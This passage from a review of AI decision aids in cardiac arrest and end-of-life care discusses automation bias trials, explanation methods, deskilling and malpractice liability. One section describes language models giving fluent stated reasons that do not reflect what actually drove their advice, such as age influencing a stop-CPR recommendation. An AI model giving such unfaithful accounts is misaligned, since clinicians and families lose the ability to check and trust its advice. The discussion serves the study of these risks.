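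In the one remaining decision, the participant ran out of time. Final answers agreed with the wrong advice in 34 of 71 cases, but that count alone would exaggerate automation bias, because 26 of the 34 answers were already wrong when the advice appeared. Participants had reached a correct answer beforehand in 31 cases and reversed only two of them (6%). Another six participants made their first decision after the advice appeared and got it wrong. It is unclear how many of them were following the advice, so it may have caused up to eight errors.

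Failing to use correct advice was a bigger problem. When participants saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer, they changed their answer in 15 cases and kept it in 51. In about half of all decisions, participants had chosen an answer before they heard the examination findings, and they seem to have become attached to it. Of the 35 participants, 18 said they considered the recommendations and 12 said they ignored them.

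The experiment had too few cases to measure the rate of automation bias precisely. With 2 reversals in 31, a rough 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 21%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each participant made several decisions. The participants also worked alone at a computer, without a team or a patient. For neurosurgery, the study counted whatever the surgeons had actually done as the right answer, though those decisions may have been wrong. Still, it shows that clinicians under time pressure can improve their decisions with imperfect software without often following its wrong advice, at least when the advice comes late. It did not test the effect of showing a recommendation from the beginning.

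### Experiments in which wrong advice did more harm

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, found a larger effect. The 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

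The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did.

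The 14-point difference probably overstates the harm, because the trial had no group without advice. If good advice raised the scores in one group, some of the difference comes from that benefit. The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, over 12 minutes each, so lack of time does not explain why they accepted the errors.

The effect can be much larger when people have learned to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

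These radiologists faced far more errors than they would with a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on their answers. Sánchez also cites research in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

In contrast, doctors in a London simulation rejected most unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose doses of fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation and could revise their doses. The researchers also asked whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they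 asked for senior help. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

This is reassuring about gross errors, such as the extreme doses used as unsafe recommendations, which included a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A wrong forecast is harder to recognise. If the predicted chance of survival is 2% but should be 12%, nothing at the bedside shows the error, and both numbers look plausible during CPR. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor when the advice was unsafe, so they seem to have judged it mostly on what they already knew.

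### Does time pressure make people rely on software more?

Researchers disagree about whether people rely more on available help when they are under time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats this effect as well established and cites seven studies in support. Rosbach and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since one of the experiments they cite found more reliance under time pressure and another found less.

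Their own experiment produced both kinds of result. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. In each session, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

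| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgements reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversals | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more, but did not make them reverse correct judgements more often. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that a particular DNA test requires. The errors in the reversed judgements were larger under time pressure, but there were only 19 reversals with time pressure and 19 without, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

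The overall rate of reversals was 38 in 560, or about 7%. The 560 include every estimate that the experts made with AI, even where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among estimates that wrong advice could have spoiled. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without AI, and no group repeated the task unaided. The AI improved the average estimate, yet at the threshold that matters for treatment, the experts went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. A model for stopping CPR could likewise improve survival estimates on average but move some patients across the threshold for stopping.

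The findings probably conflict because participants saw the AI's advice at different points. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment in which participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In another, participants made their own decision first, and extra time made them more willing to adopt the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, participants under time pressure stayed closer to whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision.

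The pathology and trauma results fit this explanation. In the second pathology session, the experts saw the AI's number from the start, two weeks after making their own estimates. In the trauma experiment, most participants had already chosen an answer when they saw the recommendation, and few changed it. The explanation is still tentative because the two experiments that suggested it tested non-experts on tasks such as predicting students' grades.

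Advice can also come too late to use. In the trauma cases with recommendations, participants had made 134 of 408 decisions before any recommendation appeared. Earlier advice would reach more people in time, but the software would have less information, so more of its advice would be wrong, and people would probably find that advice harder to resist.

When software updates a survival estimate throughout CPR, its effect may depend on when the team leader learns the estimate. A hurried leader who can see it on a monitor from the first minute may never form an independent view. If a colleague reveals it only when the team is considering whether to stop, the leader will already have a view but may be reluctant to change it.

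### Which remedies fit into the seconds available?

The simplest remedy is to decide before seeing the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which this made people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong, so it protects against wrong advice but also leads people to reject some good advice. The trauma experiment gives a rough idea of this trade-off. After deciding first, participants abandoned 2 of 31 correct answers when the advice was wrong and corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers when it was right.

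Suppose that doctors are right in 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions without help, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The results at those rates would be roughly:

| Share of advice that is right | Correct if doctors always follow it | Correct if doctors decide first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 640 |
| 75% | 750 | 660 |
| 90% | 900 | 680 |

Deciding before seeing the software's advice works better than simply following it if the software is no more accurate than the doctors, but much worse if the software is far more accurate. However, the table gives all mistakes equal weight, and wrongly stopping CPR is usually worse than continuing too long. A hospital could therefore ask staff for an independent judgement before showing them any advice to stop, but let them act at once on advice to continue.

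The team leader could say "continue" or "stop" aloud before a colleague reads out the AI's estimate, while someone else keeps up the compressions. This would take only a few seconds. Deciding first suits emergency calls less well, because holding back the alert until the call-taker decides loses the time it was supposed to save. It makes no sense with a public defibrillator, since most bystanders cannot judge the rhythm.

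Developers could also make the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. This takes none of the user's time, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found an unwelcome side effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic lung disease. Some saw all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

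| On the predictions the AI should withhold | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42 of every 100 necessary treatments, 11 more than without AI. Some may have read the message as a "no", although they had confirmed that it was not a recommendation either way. They may also have focused on the causes the AI did mention. The comparison with "no AI" is somewhat less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because every clinician did the cases without AI first.

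The experiment also tested withholding advice under favorable conditions. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses, so their system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. Real software can only estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Clinicians who had used decision software before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than at baseline, compared with 13 for those who had not. Experience might explain the difference, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

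Sánchez reports a related result for cases in which the AI gives no warning. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but it is direct evidence that readers can miss cancers because the AI did not flag them.

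Withholding doubtful alerts could do harm in an emergency call centre, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. The Copenhagen trial could not measure this harm because the researchers randomised only flagged calls. In the older recordings, dispatchers working alone had recognised only ten of the arrests that the software missed. This suggests that the lack of an alert could have led them to miss at most those ten, far fewer than the alerts could have helped them recognise. The danger would grow if dispatchers stopped listening for signs of an arrest in general, since they would then depend on the software for nearly every case.

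Training takes no time during the emergency, but there is little evidence that it works. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output, and wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether the course reduced the problem.

A warning beside the advice looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in using AI, who all had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage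 points higher than the group without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A person can take in a red light in about a second, so this could work during CPR if the software calculates the rating in advance. But people may ignore the warning, as the Swedish dispatchers did when the software marked its advice as low-confidence. The warning also depends on the other models producing a different forecast from the mistaken one. If all four were trained on records in which doctors stopped treatment early, they could make the same error, and the light would be green.

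A colleague, if present, can also check the advice. In the London simulation, physicians asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones, so they either stopped an unsafe recommendation or sought a second opinion on it in 94% of cases. A hospital team often has a senior doctor in the room, while an ambulance crew might need to telephone one and may prefer to continue treatment in the meantime. Colleagues can also reinforce unsafe advice. Two junior physicians who had rejected the unsafe recommendation changed their minds when a nurse, played by a researcher, argued for it.

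Staff have hours or days to decide whether to withdraw life support, so they can use all these checks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, which are closer to that kind of decision than to CPR. For the faster decisions, researchers still need to test the remedies with a full team, a manikin and a running clock.

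### Can staff lose the skill to decide alone?

Even staff who use correct advice sensibly may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

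Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have changed once AI was available for others. The study also does not show whether the decline lasted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found few that mentioned the loss of skill and none that systematically tracked it over time.

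Trainees may instead fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that people who use language models mainly to get answers may get less practice at listing possible diagnoses, putting the deadliest first and changing their minds as new facts arrive. This concern is plausible but rests largely on opinion papers and surveys. One surgical trainee in the trauma experiment described learning from the AI while having no idea how accurate it was.

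Emergency services need these skills because the software will sometimes be unavailable, as it was for about a quarter of the calls in the Copenhagen trial. A dispatcher used to waiting for an alert would have received none on those calls, and might not have known that the system was down. The screen should therefore show clearly whether the software is working, so that staff do not mistake an outage for a sign that it has detected nothing.

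A call centre could also measure the loss directly by hiding the alerts on a small random share of calls and tracking how many arrests dispatchers recognised unaided each month. Hiding alerts would be hard to justify once they had been shown to save lives. Dispatchers could then practise on recorded calls, including some in which the software had missed the arrest.

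## Does it matter that a recommendation cannot be explained?

Staff might find it easier to reject wrong advice if they could see why the software gave it. Many AI decision aids give no reasons, and some give reasons that may not be the real ones.

The lack of an explanation matters more when a decision is hard to check or reverse. A dispatcher can check an unexplained alert by asking the caller another question, and a bystander can stop CPR that turns out to be unnecessary. Nobody can undo a decision to end treatment once the patient has died, so an unexplained forecast is a poor basis for it. Explanations from the software are only a partial remedy, because in experiments they have often made people more willing to follow advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

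### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people can't see how it reaches its output. This can happen in three ways:

- The model is too complex to follow. A neural network calculates its answer from a huge quantity of numbers, so even its developers may be unable to say why it flagged one call and not another.
- The owner keeps the design secret. A company could do this even with a checklist of three questions.
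- The user receives no reasons. A screen may show only an alert or a percentage, even if the developer knows what produced it.

| | Too complex? | Secret? | No reasons given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen call-listening software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Termination-of-resuscitation rules | No | No | No, the criteria are the reasons |
| Outcome predictors that learn from data | Neural networks are, models with a few weights are not | Varies | Varies |
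| Commercial language models | Yes | Mostly | They give reasons, but these may be false |

A model whose design has been published can still be too complex to explain. Anyone can download some language models and still not know why they gave a particular answer. The Dutch life-support model, by contrast, uses twelve facts with published weights, so a doctor can work out by hand how much age contributed to the result.

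Elisabeth Hildt's *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* cites a similar list by Jenna Burrell, which usefully adds users' lack of technical knowledge, since an explanation only helps someone who can understand it.

### What the Copenhagen dispatchers could not see

In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) examined the Copenhagen software against the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. The team included philosophers, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. To avoid a conflict of interest, it excluded the company that built the software, but it included Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, who had worked on the trial.

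A neural network transcribed each call, and a second program, a classifier, estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the text. If the caller said that the patient was unconscious, the estimate rose. If the caller then mentioned blue lips, it rose further, and the alert appeared.

The developers had made the software ignore background noise. An earlier version was designed to detect the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest, but it misclassified passing buses and scraping chairs as gasps. A dispatcher who heard gasping therefore had evidence the software did not use. Telling dispatchers this during training would take no time during a call and would give them a good reason not to rely on the absence of an alert.

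The reasons for individual alerts were harder to obtain. The company kept the model's details secret, so Zicari and colleagues could not examine it, though they reproduced the trial's results from anonymised data. Nobody could explain why the software worked on some calls in other languages but not on others. Callers did not know that software was analysing their calls.

The assessors also asked for the reasons behind the design. The developers preferred extra false alarms to missed arrests because they considered a missed arrest far more harmful, but the assessors found no justification for the exact balance. Because people chose that balance, they could explain it no matter how complex the model is.

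### Is tested accuracy enough?

Hildt describes two positions, the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View". Under the Validation View, staff can use a tool without understanding it if good tests show that it works. Bystanders already use public defibrillators this way. During a resuscitation, the delay from reading an explanation may outweigh its benefit.

This position sets a high standard for testing. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) compare how the Copenhagen software might develop with and without explanations. For the version without explanations, they want strong randomised trials and evidence that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark. They also want it to alert the dispatcher and make no prediction when it can't process a caller's speech well enough. The software did not meet this standard. The trial found no clear improvement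 in what dispatchers did, yet Copenhagen put the software into use in autumn 2020.

On the Explanation View, people need to know a system's reasons to catch the errors that remain in any system, even a tested one. Amann and colleagues point out that every Copenhagen alert looked equally certain. They argue that a dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could only obey or ignore it, so a tool meant to support the decision would in effect drive it. They also see a problem with trials of unexplained software, because staff have to trust it enough to use it properly before the trial has shown whether they should.

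A dispatcher who doesn't know why an alert appeared can still check it by asking again about consciousness and breathing, so the claim that dispatchers could only obey or ignore alerts seems too strong. According to both assessments, this was the protocol. Under the trial instructions described earlier, however, a dispatcher who accepted an alert sent the full response immediately, so dispatchers may not have asked again.

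Explanations could still make the check faster. Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that contributed most to an alert, for example with a method called LIME, which works even when the model is secret. LIME removes words from the transcript, runs the altered versions through the software and records how the estimate changes. Suppose the software estimates a 90% probability of cardiac arrest, and the estimate falls to 55% without the words "blue lips" but stays the same without "on the sofa". The screen would then highlight "blue lips". A dispatcher who had missed those words could act on them, while one who knew the child had been eating a blue ice lolly could dismiss the alert.

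LIME only approximates the model, so its explanation may be wrong. Hildt describes a study in which researchers applied LIME to three neural networks that detected signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Each network was more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have misidentified the regions that some of them used. A doctor could not tell from the highlighted scans which had happened.

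Nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored alerts, so it is unclear whether giving reasons would have persuaded them to act on more. Amann and colleagues think the lack of reasons may have reduced trust, but the number of false alarms is at least as good an explanation.

Dispatchers also probably could not have learned from experience when to trust the software. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw on average about 40 of the trial's 2,581 alerts in 16 months, of which perhaps seven were right. Ambulance crews also had no organised way to report back to them. Feedback alone might not have been enough, because in the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept relying on an AI system's wrong classification of patients even though the recoveries they observed contradicted it.

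Zicari and colleagues see a conflict between letting dispatchers ignore alerts and saving as many lives as possible. The harm to the patient is the same whether a dispatcher ignores a correct alert or abandons a correct suspicion because the software gives no alert. They therefore expect more deaths if dispatchers may ignore alerts than if they must obey them. This comparison leaves out the downsides of responding to false alarms.

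Amann and colleagues conclude that each tool needs its own assessment, and they oppose laws that would require explanations everywhere or ban certain kinds of model. But they see no valid argument against including explanations if these were sound, well tested and easy to understand. One possible objection, suggested by the experiments, is that even a clear explanation can make wrong advice more convincing.

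### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with deliberately biased models. They randomised 457 US hospital clinicians, who judged from written cases and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far AI changed this:

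| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To spot the error, a clinician had to recognise that the colours marked weak bones, know that weak bones are a sign of age and conclude that the prediction was based on age instead of the lungs. A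 plain message such as "age raised this score most" would save several of those steps, although the study did not test one.

Other experiments with images also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

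The London intensive care simulation suggests that doctors may not use explanations to investigate a suspicious recommendation. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the facts that had most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on the patient's risk of dying. Festor and colleagues obtained usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 physicians. These physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, even though they were under no time pressure.

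Written reasons have produced a more promising result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists. Some worked without AI, while others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms:

| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
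|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

(The last two columns cover cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but those who saw it followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of their advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not among cases where all three forms of advice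 (a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, and step-by-step reasoning) were equally right or wrong. The study is stronger evidence against showing a list of possible diagnoses than for the claim that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

The radiologists also had no time limit. The explanations averaged 189 words, which take about 45 seconds to read, and a dispatcher would often recognise a cardiac arrest in about that time without help.

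An experiment outside medicine shows that explanations can improve people's accuracy without helping them detect the AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants more accurate, but mainly because they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

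Following more advice raises accuracy when most of the advice is right. Suppose an explanation makes doctors follow 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice on yes-or-no decisions. If the software is right in 75 of 100 cases, the doctors gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 2.5. Their accuracy rises by five percentage points, but they reject fewer of the software's errors. The gain would hardly make up for the harm if those 2.5 errors meant stopping CPR too early.

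In the same experiment, participants followed the AI's advice more when they saw that its assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed, although agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be right. A display that combines several kinds of evidence could similarly make a survival forecast look convincing by showing that separate assessments of the heart rhythm and the brain scan agree, even if both came from the same flawed records.

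Bystanders may be easier to mislead than doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, including some from language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A bystander who read an explanation on their phone of why CPR was unnecessary would have little medical knowledge to help them question it.

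Explanations may be more useful to people who inspect a model before a hospital adopts it. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends examining which facts influence a model most across many patients, because a very large influence of age, race or gender may indicate bias. Age also predicts survival, so a large influence is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias. An inspector has days to investigate, and could have found the pneumonia model's overreliance on age by comparing its predictions for patients aged 79 and 81.

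### Why a language model's stated reasons may be false

A language model can explain its advice in fluent sentences, but the explanation is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the advice. The explanation may still make the model seem less opaque than the Copenhagen software.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model uses that text when producing what comes next. But any detail in the question can also influence the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

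Suppose a doctor asks a model about an 82-year-old in asystole after 20 minutes of CPR. The model recommends stopping, giving the duration of CPR and the heart rhythm as reasons. The doctor then changes only the age, to 45, and the model recommends continuing. If this happens repeatedly, age influenced the advice, although the stated reasons did not include it. A doctor who saw only the first answer would have found nothing wrong with it, since duration and rhythm are good medical reasons.

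Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found that such explanations do not faithfully reflect the model's decision. In their own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave a correct diagnosis with a wrong step-by-step explanation. The radiologists followed 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% of correct diagnoses with a correct explanation. This did no harm because the diagnoses were right, but it suggests that the radiologists were not strictly checking the answer against the reasoning.

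People's stated reasons can be incomplete too, but software is easier to check. Changing one input at a time shows what influences the advice more reliably than the model's own explanation does.

### Starting CPR and ending it

The case for relying on tested accuracy is strongest when an alert leads to CPR. A patient who doesn't need compressions will probably respond or push the rescuer away. Staff usually learn whether the alert was right once the ambulance arrives, so a call centre can measure the software's errors. Hildt notes, however, that the patient may have refused CPR in an advance directive. An explanation of the alert would not reveal this, but the crew can stop if they find the document.

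Ending CPR or life support is different because it is irreversible and a forecast of death can be self-fulfilling. If clinicians stop treatment because of the forecast, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, even if continued treatment would have saved them. The Validation View depends on good tests, but the usual tests of accuracy are least reliable for these decisions.

An explanation from the software cannot fill this gap. If a model has learned to forecast death from records in which doctors withdrew life support after a bad brain scan, the software may accurately list the scan as the reason for its forecast. The doctor will probably find this convincing because it matches what doctors already believe, but the forecast could still be wrong.

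A model that people can inspect, used along with evidence about patients whose treatment continued, is therefore better for these decisions. Such a model need not be less accurate. Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that combines machine learning with written medical rules. The machine-learning part alone was about 85% accurate, and the combined tool was about 94 to 95% accurate. Some of that gain may come from passing difficult cases to a senior psychiatrist, which would also be a sensible option for software that advises on life support.

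### What reasons do families deserve?

According to Zicari and colleagues, a patient's family expects to know that staff did everything possible and that no person or machine made an error. The family may not need to know how the software works if treatment continues, but if a doctor proposes to end it, "the computer predicts a 2% chance" does not adequately explain why.

A family needs to know the main reasons for a forecast so that they can correct mistakes. If the doctor says that the forecast is poor mainly because the patient lay without CPR for 15 minutes, his daughter may reply that she was on the phone with him five minutes before the ambulance came. If she were given only a percentage, she would not know that the call mattered. Hildt cites some authors who think that patients only need to know that a tool is normally reliable. That may be enough for a low-risk test, but it is not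 enough for a resuscitation decision.

People can still disagree with a recommendation when they can see the reasons for it. Hildt describes an experimental program that advises on whether to start, continue or withdraw treatment. Its developers trained it on 69 published ethics cases, and it agreed with ethicists in 75% of the test cases. It combines medical facts and the patient's preferences into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 strongly favours treatment, and it shows how much each consideration counted. In one case, the patient's best interest scored almost 1 and autonomy about 0.2. A family could see that autonomy had counted for little and object, but they could not tell from the numbers what the program meant by autonomy or why 0.2 was the right score.

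The doctor's own reasons for the decision matter more to the family than how the software works. A doctor can present a forecast like any other test result, saying what it predicts, how often it has been wrong, how many similar patients continued treatment, and which other findings support it. They should also discuss what the patient would have considered an acceptable recovery, which an explanation of a survival forecast can't tell them. In intensive care there is usually time for this conversation. If an unexplained score is the doctor's only reason to end treatment, the team should continue treatment while it looks for better evidence.

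## Who is liable when AI advice contributes to a wrong decision?

A doctor who follows or rejects a computer's advice to end treatment may later have to defend the decision in court. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a support tool without legal autonomy, so under existing law responsibility falls on people and organisations rather than the software. In practice that usually means the clinician and the employer, although new EU rules will soon make it easier to claim compensation from the developer.

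In experiments, mock jurors were harder on doctors who wrongly overrode AI than on doctors who made the same mistake without AI. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead clinicians to follow AI advice they doubt.

### What a family has to prove

In both the US and Germany, a patient claiming negligence must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). A doctor breaches that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. A doctor can therefore make a wrong decision without being negligent.

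Countries differ in who applies this standard. In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, cite two leading English cases. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice, even if other doctors disagree. Under *Bolitho*, the court must also be satisfied that this body's opinion has a logical basis.

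As long as doctors are divided about an AI tool, an English doctor with good reasons could probably defend either following or overriding it. That freedom may shrink if, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) predict in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, the legal incentive to accept AI advice grows as more doctors use it. They expect this because people judge reasonable care partly by what is common.

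### One case, four ways

Suppose a 60-year-old man's heart stops on a hospital ward. After 16 minutes of CPR he is in asystole, and the team has found no reversible cause. The software estimates his chance of survival at 1% and advises stopping. Some competent doctors would stop, and others would continue for a few more minutes.

| | The advice is right: he cannot survive | The advice is wrong: he would survive with more CPR |
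|---|---|---|
| Doctor stops | He dies, and the decision did no harm | He dies because of the decision, but nobody can show it |
| Doctor continues | He dies after a longer attempt | He survives, and there is nothing to sue over |

If a doctor stops resuscitation on an AI's advice, the family will know that a computer recommended stopping and that the patient died, but not whether the advice was right. They may sue in either case, and the doctor would have to show that stopping was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The software's advice would be part of that defence, but a court would probably also expect the doctor to have considered the heart rhythm, the duration of CPR and the possible causes of the arrest.

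The family would also have to prove causation, which is difficult after a cardiac arrest. In England, they would normally have to show that the patient would probably have survived with proper care, meaning a chance above 50%. Only about 11.5% of UK hospital patients in asystole survive to discharge, so the claim would usually fail even if the doctor had stopped resuscitation carelessly. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, which makes a claim there more realistic.

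If the doctor continues CPR and the man dies anyway, the family has little to claim for. A claim is more complicated if he survives with severe brain damage, because courts have often been reluctant to treat continued life as a harm. It would be strongest if he had refused CPR and the team had ignored the refusal.

For this patient, then, the risk of losing a lawsuit looks small whatever the doctor does. But doctors can also fear a complaint, an investigation or a newspaper story, none of which requires proof of causation.

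The doctor is more exposed to liability when the software advises continuing. Suppose it gives the man a 12% chance and recommends more CPR, but the doctor stops. The family's lawyer now has a time-stamped warning that the doctor disregarded. A doctor worried about this will tend to follow advice to continue, even for a patient who seems to have no chance.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

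### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

The closest experiments concern radiologists, who often work with AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a study that researchers led by Grayson Baird and Michael Bernstein published in May 2025. In the study, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The researchers varied only what they told participants about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

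| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

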